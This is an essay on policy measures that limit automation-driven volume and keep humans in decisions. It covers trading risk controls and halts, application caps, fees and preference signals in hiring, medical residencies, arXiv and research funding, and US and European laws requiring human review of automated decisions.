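Some US brokers once let fast clients send unchecked orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name. Checks took time, so a broker that ran them could lose clients to one that didn't. The SEC banned this practice in a rule adopted in 2010. Brokers now have to block orders that exceed a client's credit limit or appear to be mistakes. Brokers still compete on speed, but all of them must run the checks, so a broker no longer loses business merely for having them.

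The SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to have risk controls, was already in force when Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, so a legal duty to have controls doesn't ensure that they work. The EU's requirements, in force since January 2018, are more detailed. Firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, size and number of their orders, test their programs before using them, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

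Automatic limits and a trader's cancellation together stopped most of a mistaken order at Citigroup in London. On May 2, 2022, the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it and sent the rest to a program that would sell it over the day. The trader saw a pop-up containing 711 warnings but could dismiss it without reading them all. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order. UK regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million in 2024.

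Adding a person to approve the order would have helped only if that person had read the warnings. A lower automatic limit would have stopped the whole order even if no one had noticed the mistake.

The EU requirements apply whenever a program decides details such as an order's price or timing with little or no human involvement. They therefore cover AI agents that trade, even though the drafters had simpler programs in mind. Limits on order size work the same way whatever produces the order. Testing AI agents is harder, because an agent that devises new strategies may behave in ways its developers never tested.

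### How much time these measures give people

To keep a person in trading decisions, a measure has to give that person enough time to decide.

| Measure | Time it allows |
|---|---|
| IEX's delay | 0.00035 seconds |
| Alpha's delay since 2023 | 0.001 seconds |
| Taiwan's auctions before March 2020 | Up to about 5 seconds |
| US pause in a single share | 5 minutes |
| First US market-wide halt | 15 minutes |

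The exchange delays are far too short for a person to use, but Taiwan's five-second auction intervals could leave enough time to react. Someone who needs three seconds to read a headline and respond could have withdrawn an outdated price in time if the news arrived in the first two seconds of an interval, or about 40% of the time. A person posting prices would have done better than under continuous trading but would still have lost to machines on the other 60% of news. Neither study of Taiwan measured how many orders people entered by hand, so it is unknown whether the auctions kept more people in trading.

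Longer halts return some decisions to people. In 15 minutes, a firm's staff can call clients, change a program's limits or keep it switched off after the halt. But people make these decisions only after a large fall, and automated trading resumes when the halt ends.

The EU's controls require a trading system to shut off any strategy that has repeated itself more than a set number of times, and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on. This would have been appropriate for Knight's runaway program. But each firm chooses its own number, and a firm that sets it high enough will rarely need the employee's approval.

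## Caps, fees and scarce signals: what reduced mass applications

Trading halts and delays address speed, but the bigger problem in hiring and research funding is the number of applications. Whoever handles the applications can cap them, charge a fee for each one, or give each applicant a few tokens to mark the places they want most. Language models make applications easier to write, but they don't change the cap, the fee or the number of tokens.

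### A cap that employers can lift

Horton and colleagues tested a soft cap in a field experiment on about 46,000 job posts in an online labor market. For a random half of the posts, the site hid the job from new applicants once it had 50 active applications or had been open for five days. Employers could reopen the job with one click.

The cap reduced the number of applicants by 11%, and by more for jobs where extra applicants were least likely to matter. It had no discernible effect on whether employers hired someone or on the quality of the match. Employers who had good reason to want more applicants could still get them.

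An 11% cut is small compared with the increases employers now report. If applications doubled, it would still leave 78% more than before. But a fixed cap removes more applications as volume rises. A limit of 50 excludes ten people if 60 want to apply for a job and 150 if 200 do, unless the employer lifts it.

The cap also rewards speed, because the first 50 applicants fill it. If applications for Losowsky's job at The Markup had arrived at an even rate, the first 50 would have come within an hour and a half. Many people with jobs would still have been at work then, but software that applies automatically could have responded at once. A job board could avoid this by collecting applications for a few days and passing on a random 50, much as a batch auction ignores small differences in arrival time. With either method, a recruiter could read all 50 in just over four hours.

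### Preference signals for medical residencies

New doctors in the US apply to train in hospital residency programs, which interview some of them. A central system then matches the two sides using their rankings. The match began in the 1950s to relieve congestion in making and accepting offers. Roth (2026) explains in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency* that electronic applications have since caused congestion at the earlier stages of applying and interviewing.

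*Five Is Not Enough* (White, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports that family medicine applicants applied to more than 50 programs on average between 2016 and 2023. Graduates of US medical schools need to rank only about ten to match reliably.

Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) introduced preference signals in the 2021 season, after a required second written application had done little to change applicants' behavior. Each applicant could signal special interest in five programs. Other specialties then adopted signals, giving each applicant between three and 30. Some specialties have two tiers, with a few gold signals for an applicant's favorite programs and more silver ones for the next group.

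In the 2024 season, applications per applicant fell by 30% from the year before in dermatology and otolaryngology, 20% in orthopedic surgery and 12% in family medicine, but only 2% in pediatrics, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the application service that most specialties use. The AAMC's preliminary figures for the 2025 season showed a further fall of 7.3% overall and nearly 30% in some specialties. Fritz's *Update from Leadership* reported that early in the 2026 season, total applications were down by nearly another 7% and the average per applicant had fallen in every group of applicants.

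Later figures for family medicine, which White and colleagues took from the AAMC, are less encouraging. They run to May 2026 and include a supplementary round for people who didn't match at first. Family medicine introduced five signals in 2024.

| Average family medicine applications per applicant | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD graduates | 35.5 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 29.8 |
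| DO (osteopathic) graduates | 51.8 | 50.8 | 44.7 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| International graduates | 64.5 | 60.5 | 50.5 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| All applicants | 56.1 | 53.1 | 45.5 | 40.6 | 41.0 |

The average fell by 5% in the year before signals began, 14% in their first year and 11% in their second, then rose slightly because international graduates sent more applications. The AAMC had already noted in the 2024 season that international graduates' applications were still rising gradually across all specialties. These graduates often have more trouble getting interviews, which gives them more reason to keep applying widely.

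### How much of the fall is due to signals

The AAMC warned in the 2024 season that it was too soon to attribute the fall in applications to signals. Advisers and specialty organizations had for several years been urging students to apply to fewer programs. In August 2024 the AAMC also began showing applicants how often each program had interviewed people with and without a signal. Dana Dunleavy, who directs its research on selection, says the drop became dramatic only after this change. If so, signals worked partly because applicants could see how rarely programs interviewed people who hadn't sent one.

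Fees changed in the 2025 season too. Applicants now pay $11 for each of their first 30 applications in a specialty and $30 for each one after that. Someone who sends 41 applications pays $660, half of it for the last 11. The new fees reduced the total cost for most applicants, but the jump in price gives them a reason to stop at 30.

Differences between specialties are the best evidence that signals themselves matter. *A Review of Program Signaling Effects, Perceptions, and Trends for Medical Residencies*, by Valadez, Liang and colleagues, covers 31 studies, most from the first years of signaling. In urology, which gave each applicant five signals, applications kept rising. In obstetrics and gynecology, which gave 18 in two tiers, applications per applicant didn't change at first. In orthopedic surgery, which gave 30, both applicants and program directors reported a fall.

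Giving applicants more signals could reduce applications more than giving them fewer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply to a specialty with 100 programs, and each program interviews 100 people. If every applicant has five signals, the average program receives 50. It has to fill at least half of its interviews with people who didn't signal, so applying without a signal is still worthwhile. If every applicant has 30 signals, the average program receives 300, three times as many as it has interviews. An application without a signal then has almost no chance of success, and most applicants apply to only about 30 programs.

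A large allowance therefore works much like a cap on applications. It also makes each signal less informative, since a program learns only that it is among an applicant's top 30.

### Applicants who don't signal

| Specialty | Interview rate with a signal | Interview rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, with three signals | 21.1% | 3.7% |
| Family medicine, with five signals | 42% | 15% |
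| Urology, with five signals | 54.2% | 40.5% |

These gaps overstate the effect of a signal. Applicants say they choose where to signal partly by how likely an interview seems, so some would have got the interview anyway.

In specialties with a single tier of signals, interview rates for the 2025 season were "nearly zero" for applicants who didn't signal, according to AAMC's *Program Signals*. That probably fits specialties with many signals better than it fits family medicine, where 15% of applicants who didn't signal got an interview the year before. In orthopedic surgery, just over half of program directors said they interviewed only applicants who had signaled.

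People with poor advice are likely to suffer most when signals are scarce. A student who sends several signals to programs that would never accept them can't get those signals back. Valadez and colleagues describe obstetrics applicants who relied on word of mouth and wanted a list of programs that ignore anyone who doesn't signal. The AAMC found that MD graduates benefited most from signals, while results for DO and international graduates varied by specialty.

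Signals have helped program directors decide which applications to read, but they haven't kept screening software out. In July 2025, while applications were falling, the AAMC began offering all programs free use of Cortex, a screening tool that it says halves the time faculty spend on review. Faculty still review candidates, but at a program that interviews only people who signal, an application without a signal may go unread.

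### Why a signal survives AI writing

An applicant can use a chatbot to tell each of 50 programs that it is their first choice. But if the application service allows only five signals, each signal sent to one program is one that can't go to another, however good the applicant's writing tools are.

This protection works only if someone counts the signals and limits each person to one account. Medical graduates' signals are fairly easy to count because their schools and exam boards know who they are. On an open job board, a person with ten accounts would have ten times as many signals, so the board would have to check identities.

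Signals also show interest, not ability, so they replace only part of what a cover letter used to reveal.

AI could still influence where applicants send their signals. It might help them find programs that suit them, which would make a signal more informative. But if everyone asked the same chatbot, it might send them all to the same programs. Signals were already concentrated in the 2024 season, when 10% of programs received 24% of the signals in specialties with small allowances and 18% in specialties with large ones. White and colleagues propose that family medicine move to 10 to 15 signals in two tiers, partly to spread them more widely.

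### Charging for each application

A fee limits applications without anyone having to choose the right number. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* found that when a large online labor market began charging workers to apply, they sent fewer bids, chose jobs that suited them better, and put more effort into standing out, for example by messaging employers directly. But they also became more cautious, applying less often for jobs that needed unfamiliar skills or came from employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. A fee may therefore improve current matches while making it harder for people to move into new kinds of work.

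Application fees especially burden newcomers, who have to pay for many applications before anyone hires them. Filippas, Fradkin and Horton (2023), in *Subsidizing Job Search Considered Harmful*, studied a market where workers pay to apply with coins that cost 15 cents each. An application takes one to six coins, or 15 to 90 cents. In late 2020 the platform randomly gave 753,609 new workers 20, 40, 60 or 80 free coins; the usual amount was 20.

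Workers with 80 coins sent 47% more applications than those with 20. They were nearly 30% more likely to find work, and their average earnings were 12% higher. There was little sign that they took these jobs from other workers. So the fee had been keeping some newcomers from getting work.

Filippas and colleagues still conclude that the extra coins did more harm than good on average, because the time workers spent on the extra applications was worth more than the extra earnings. Only about 10% of workers with 80 coins earned more than the $12 their coins were worth.

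Chatbots have probably changed this calculation since 2020. If AI cuts the time an application takes, free coins waste less of newcomers' time. But the effort of applying also kept many workers from using up their coins. Without that effort, they would probably send more applications, and limiting them would depend more on the fee.

Fees also affect people unequally. Ninety cents is about a minute's pay for a programmer who charges $54 an hour and 18 minutes' pay for someone who charges $3. Preference signals avoid this because every applicant gets the same number. The AAMC gave 4,300 applicants a 60% discount on up to 50 applications in the 2025 season, but it still faces an antitrust lawsuit from a physician who says it overcharges. Discounts help poorer applicants but also weaken the fee's effect on how many applications they send.

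### Paying to say "available now"

Employers who contact workers directly waste time on those too busy to reply. As a remedy, *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) tested charging workers a small fee to say they were available. The experiment took place on a large online labor market that also uses 15-cent coins. One of the paper's four authors works for the marketplace under a pen name.

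Workers there could already state their availability for free. When the feature was new, 45% said they were available for more than 30 hours a week, and this helped employers find willing workers. By the time of the experiment, 88.6% said they were that available. These workers accepted 37.9% of employers' invitations, almost exactly the same share as workers who described themselves only as open to offers. An invitation is worth having even if the worker declines it, so workers had little reason to admit to being busy.

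In July 2021 the platform began renting workers an "available now" badge for two coins, or 30 cents, a week. The badge didn't move them up the search results. All workers in certain technical fields could rent it, but only a random half of employers could see it. Those employers sent 9.7% more invitations to workers with badges and made 2.6% more contracts in total. Workers without badges didn't lose out as a group, because employers who could see the badges sent more invitations overall.

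The workers who rented badges already had more contracts than average but were also much more likely to accept an invitation. Software that steered employers toward the least busy workers would have directed invitations to people less likely to accept them.

A fee this small can work because an invitation is worth much less to someone who expects to refuse it. Two years later, workers still received about 50% more invitations when they had the badge, so novelty doesn't explain the effect. The fee gave employers better information and left them to choose whom to contact. In *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar approach for applicants, who now struggle to show real interest because AI has made applying so easy.

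### arXiv's two papers a month

Researchers post papers on the website arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators check that each one meets basic standards. In September 2026, the moderators and staff faced 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people used to face a practical limit on how fast they could write papers, and that AI has put this limit in doubt.

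The site tried narrower measures before it limited how many papers people could submit. Gault (2026) reports that the site stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers in late 2025. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. On October 1 it limited every submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once.

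Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They had grown by an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years, and at that rate October's total would have been about 41,500. This is only one month of data, but it shows no sign of a slowdown.

Submissions could still grow a lot under the cap. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each could have sent all of October's submissions within the limit. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Five co-authors taking turns could submit ten papers a month.

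But total submissions may not be the best measure of the cap's success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a relatively small share of authors send many low-quality papers and delay everyone else's by days or weeks. The cap could reduce the time moderators spend on these authors' papers even while total submissions rise. Waiting times and the number of low-quality papers per submitter would show whether it has.

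The cap most restricts researchers who produce good work quickly. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have, even though AI tools can help a researcher get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half a month's allowance. The cap keeps people in charge of moderation for now, but arXiv calls it a stopgap while it improves its tools and procedures.

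### Limits from research funders

Research funders have a similar problem, and each application takes expert reviewers much longer to read. Since September 25, 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals* lists a few exceptions, such as training grants. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the NIH says that relatively few investigators average more than six a year, but that AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40. Someone who used to send 40 applications now has to drop 34, while most researchers lose nothing. The limit therefore can't do much about a general rise in which many people each send one or two more.

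Job sites limited applications before chatbots became common. Freelancer already capped bids when it launched its AI writing button, and the coin system dates from at least 2020. These sites can enforce a limit because every application passes through them, whereas an employer that advertises on several job boards has no such control.

The UK's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), usually caps applications per institution rather than per researcher. One of its doctoral training competitions allowed each organization to lead only one application. Salmon (2026) notes in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that this moves some of the selection work to universities, which have to choose among their own researchers. They may choose with less care or experience than the funder, whose reviewers never see the ideas that universities reject.

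In October 2026, NLnet, a foundation that funds internet technology, banned applicants from using generative AI to write proposals, except to support accessibility needs (NLnet, 2026). It wanted writing a proposal to take effort again. The year before, it had allowed moderate, documented use and received what its strategy director called an "avalanche" of weak proposals. The ban is harder to enforce than a cap because NLnet can count applications but can't reliably tell whether AI wrote them. Honest applicants may therefore give up a useful tool while others keep using it.

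Funders don't always know how much of a surge AI has caused. *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus*, in the newsletter Think Ordo! (2026), reports that the European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 grants for early-career researchers, about 60% more than the year before. With 373 grants planned, fewer than 5% of applicants can succeed. But the council had opened the competition to people up to ten years past their doctorate, so some of the increase would have happened without AI.

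In a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research, CRANE automated the reading instead. It used AI to reject half of the applications before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After researchers objected, CRANE agreed to look again at every application, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports. Their objections brought people back into the process without a new law.

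UKRI is testing AI assessment only on past applications, where it can compare the results with people's decisions. It also plans to have staff reject some applications early and to make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. If each applicant has to review five others, 100 applications bring 500 reviews and 1,000 bring 5,000, so the supply of reviews grows with the number of applications. The reviewing also adds work for anyone who sends a careless application, but it takes time from serious applicants too, and some of them may ask a chatbot to write their reviews.

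## Laws that require a person to decide or to answer

Caps and fees reduce the number of applications without requiring anyone to read them. Some laws do require a person to take part, though what that person has to do varies a lot.

| What the law demands | Example | Who must act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes the decision | Illinois's rule on medical denials | Health insurers | In force |
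| A person reviews the decision on request | Colorado's law on automated decisions | Employers, lenders, landlords and others | Takes effect January 1, 2027, but a court order has held up enforcement |
| A person answers the phone on request | Spain's customer service law | Large companies and providers of essential services | Companies have until December 28, 2026 to comply |
| Notice that software is used | New York City's Local Law 144, which also requires an audit | Employers and employment agencies | In force since 2023 |

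A notice does not change the machine's decision, but people can learn from it that there is something to contest. Fewer than a quarter of health insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI, according to Mello and colleagues. Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut have had to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

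### Medical denials that only a clinician can make

Some US states let only a licensed clinician refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) gives the example of Illinois, where only a "clinical peer" may issue such a denial and an insurer can't rely solely on an automated process. California has had a similar rule since January 2025 and also requires insurers to check periodically that their AI tools are accurate. Under rules like these, software can still approve requests on its own. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time.

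Most of these laws cover only decisions about medical necessity. An insurer that refuses a claim because the plan excludes the treatment may not need a clinician. The laws also don't cover most workers who get insurance through an employer. Most of these workers are in self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself, and the federal law ERISA generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. People with the same insurer's name on their cards can therefore have different rights.

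Federal rules require a person to review or decide some health insurance denials. In Medicare Advantage, insurers can't judge medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review each denial based on medical necessity. In Medicaid plans run by insurers, someone with appropriate expertise must decide whether to deny a service. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the government hasn't explained what that means when software does the reviewing.

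Enforcement has relied on older, general duties. The US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. The resulting settlement created a fund to compensate patients. The case didn't necessarily involve AI, so a regulator may not need a new AI law to act against unreviewed denials. Patients have also brought class actions over insurers' algorithms, and those cases were still in the courts in May 2026. The Trump administration wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and it is unclear whether the rules on clinicians would survive.

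KFF describes what the laws require but doesn't measure whether clinicians now decide more cases. Self-insured plans are exempt from the state laws, and many insurers handle claims for both exempt and regulated plans in the same state. Researchers could compare how long clinicians spend on denials for each kind of plan, before and after a law takes effect. The comparison would understate the law's effect if an insurer changed its procedure for all plans.

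### Reviews for rejected job applicants

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of their hiring software, publish a summary and notify applicants. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, so an employer can decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters are still in charge. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants about their use of AI, and it prohibits uses that discriminate. Neither law entitles a rejected applicant to a human review.

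Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer whose software materially influences the rejection of a job applicant must explain the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review," which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the software's limits, and must consider the available evidence rather than default to the software's answer. The law largely exempts health insurers and hospitals, except as employers. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, and it replaces a broader 2024 AI act that never took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

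Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the employer 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week, to cover all the employers, lenders and landlords in the state that use such software. The attorney general can also assign existing staff.

Enforcement may not begin when the law takes effect on January 1. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier act in April 2026, and LawFuel reports that the resulting court order pausing enforcement also covers the new law. xAI has up to 28 days after Colorado finalizes its rules to ask the court to block enforcement, and the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Mills reported in October that enforcement was still on hold. Once the pause ends, the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious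 and intentional violations." Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticizes this policy because it isn't binding.

California's rules also start on January 1, 2027, but they apply only when a business makes an important decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that doesn't meet this test must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. This duty doesn't apply to software that only assesses whether an applicant can do the job, provided it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.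 That exception could cover much of the screening software employers use.

California therefore gives employers a reason to have a person make a real decision in the first place, because its rules then don't apply. Colorado's rules apply even if a person makes the final decision, as long as software materially influenced it. Colorado's law expressly includes ranking, so it could help the 950 applicants whom a recruiter never looks at because software placed them below the top 50.

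### European rules on automated decisions

Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects. When the law allows one because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid the law by having an employee sign the loan refusal.

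The EU's AI Act will require employers that use "high-risk" systems, including software that analyzes résumés, to assign trained people with the authority to oversee them, but those people won't have to decide every application. The Act's duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission had proposed postponing them, and the regulation that did so took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. They will now begin on December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

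In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 30, 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed something broader, an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact," which would cover human oversight and independent checks. A shared standard could reduce the advantage of moving to a country with looser rules, but employers and insurers would not have to comply until governments made it law.

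### A person on the phone

Spain's law covers customers' access to a person but not what that person decides. Companies can't use answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service, according to Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026). A caller who asks for a person must get one within three minutes at least 95% of the time, on average. Callers who are unhappy with the agent can ask for a supervisor, which helps if the agent lacks the authority to solve the problem.

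Spain's Customer Service Act covers large companies and those that provide essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025). It took effect on December 28, 2025, but KPMG (2026) notes that companies have a year to adapt. Outside auditors will check compliance every year, according to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*. It is too early to know whether customers will reach a person more often.

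A company could meet the target and still frustrate its customers. The three minutes start when the customer asks for a person, but if a bot takes four minutes to recognize that request and an agent answers two minutes later, the company may count the six-minute wait as a success. The 95% average also allows 500 out of 10,000 requests a month to take longer than three minutes, and these could all fall in the busiest hours. An auditor would need recordings of the calls as well as the waiting times in the company's own system.

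US senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. Their bill would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the US on request. The location requirement would protect American jobs as well as access to a person.

### Whether a required signature changes anything

The main objection to all these laws is that a person can sign the machine's decision without considering it, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did in about a second per claim. Mello and colleagues call this the "toothless human-in-the-loop" and report worries that insurers, to save money, press reviewers to follow AI recommendations. A signature could even leave patients worse off, because it makes an unexamined denial look like a doctor's judgment.

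Lawmakers can make it harder for a company to defend a reviewer's signing off without considering the evidence by specifying how independent the reviewer must be and what records the company must keep. Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August required a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision and, where feasible, didn't work under the person who had. Managers couldn't steer the reviewer or retaliate, and the reviewer couldn't use automated decision software for help. The company had to answer within 45 days, give reasons specific to the evidence and keep timestamps of the review. If those timestamps showed 50 reviews in 10 seconds, the company would struggle to argue that anyone had considered the evidence.

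Even this draft had gaps. It set a deadline for the review but no minimum time for reading. In one of its examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low. This check would catch a technical fault but wouldn't help a customer who could repay the debt despite a low score.

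SIFMA (2026), a financial industry trade group, argues that a reviewer's competence and authority matter more than separation from the original decision-maker. This is reasonable for a small lender, where the only other person who understands loans may work for the person who refused the application. But competence doesn't protect a reviewer from a manager who wants the refusal to stand. The attorney general replaced the August draft with an interim draft on October 6, and Crenshaw still considers the interim draft's rules on human review stricter than the law requires.

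The interim draft also presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw objects that this punishes accuracy, since a careful recruiter will often agree with good software. Agreement is weak evidence of influence, but an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that its recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Without the presumption, an employer whose recruiters approve everything could claim that people had made every decision. An employer wrongly caught by it would mainly have to give an explanation and perhaps a review.

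An exemption in Colorado's law may matter more. It covers software that only summarizes information for a person, as long as the software produces no score, recommendation or similar inference. Yet Mello and colleagues worry that a summary can suggest the answer. For example, a summary that opens with a two-year gap in someone's résumé could lead an employer to reject the applicant, even if it recommends nothing. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that clinicians assess complex requests without an AI summary, even if that saves less time.

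From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must publicly report how many enforcement actions the state has brought and how often it gave companies time to fix a violation. These figures won't show whether reviews change decisions. The number of reviews and the share that reversed a decision would be more useful, and companies could calculate both from the records that the August draft required them to keep.

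### What happens when the law binds only one side

Nearly all these laws bind the party that makes the decision or runs the phone line, which makes sense because an applicant's chatbot can't reject anyone. But applicants, hospitals and customers can still automate, so the party that must use people may get more work than those people can handle.

A rule that a clinician must review any denial based on medical necessity makes those denials more expensive. Suppose the review costs an insurer $30. Denying a $20 test then costs more than paying for it, so the insurer pays. This protects patients who need the test, but it also helps a hospital whose software orders more $20 tests than patients need. The insurer might respond by automating denials on other grounds, such as missing documents, or by automating cuts to the price it pays. Clinicians could then sign fewer denials even though the insurer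 treats claims no more carefully than before.

Customers' AI agents could multiply phone requests to speak to a person. If 600 callers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes six minutes, a company needs at least 60 representatives. If AI agents double the requests, it needs at least 120, and a law like Spain's prevents it from relying on a bot alone. The company could refuse to talk to software, as some service representatives already do. A regulator would then have to decide whether a customer keeps the right to a person when an AI agent makes the call.

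The problem could be worst in hiring. Suppose 1,200 people apply for one job and the employer's software rejects all but one. A recruiter could have read every application in 100 hours, at five minutes each. A proper review with written reasons might take 15 minutes. If 5% of the rejected applicants request one, the reviews take 15 hours. If every rejected applicant's software requests a review automatically, the reviews take 300 hours, three times as long as reading every application.

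The employer might then have a recruiter read a sample of the applications without software, which would bring a person back into the decision. It could also argue that 300 hours of reviews isn't commercially reasonable. In the August draft, the relevant factors included the cost of a review and the supply of qualified reviewers, so applicants could lose the right to a review at the same time as AI made reviews easy to request.

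Lawmakers could instead give each applicant a small number of guaranteed reviews a year. Applicants would save them for the jobs they wanted most, as medical graduates do with preference signals, and employers couldn't cite the total volume as a reason to refuse them. Someone would have to count each applicant's requests across employers. A large job board could do this for its own users, but not for people who apply elsewhere.
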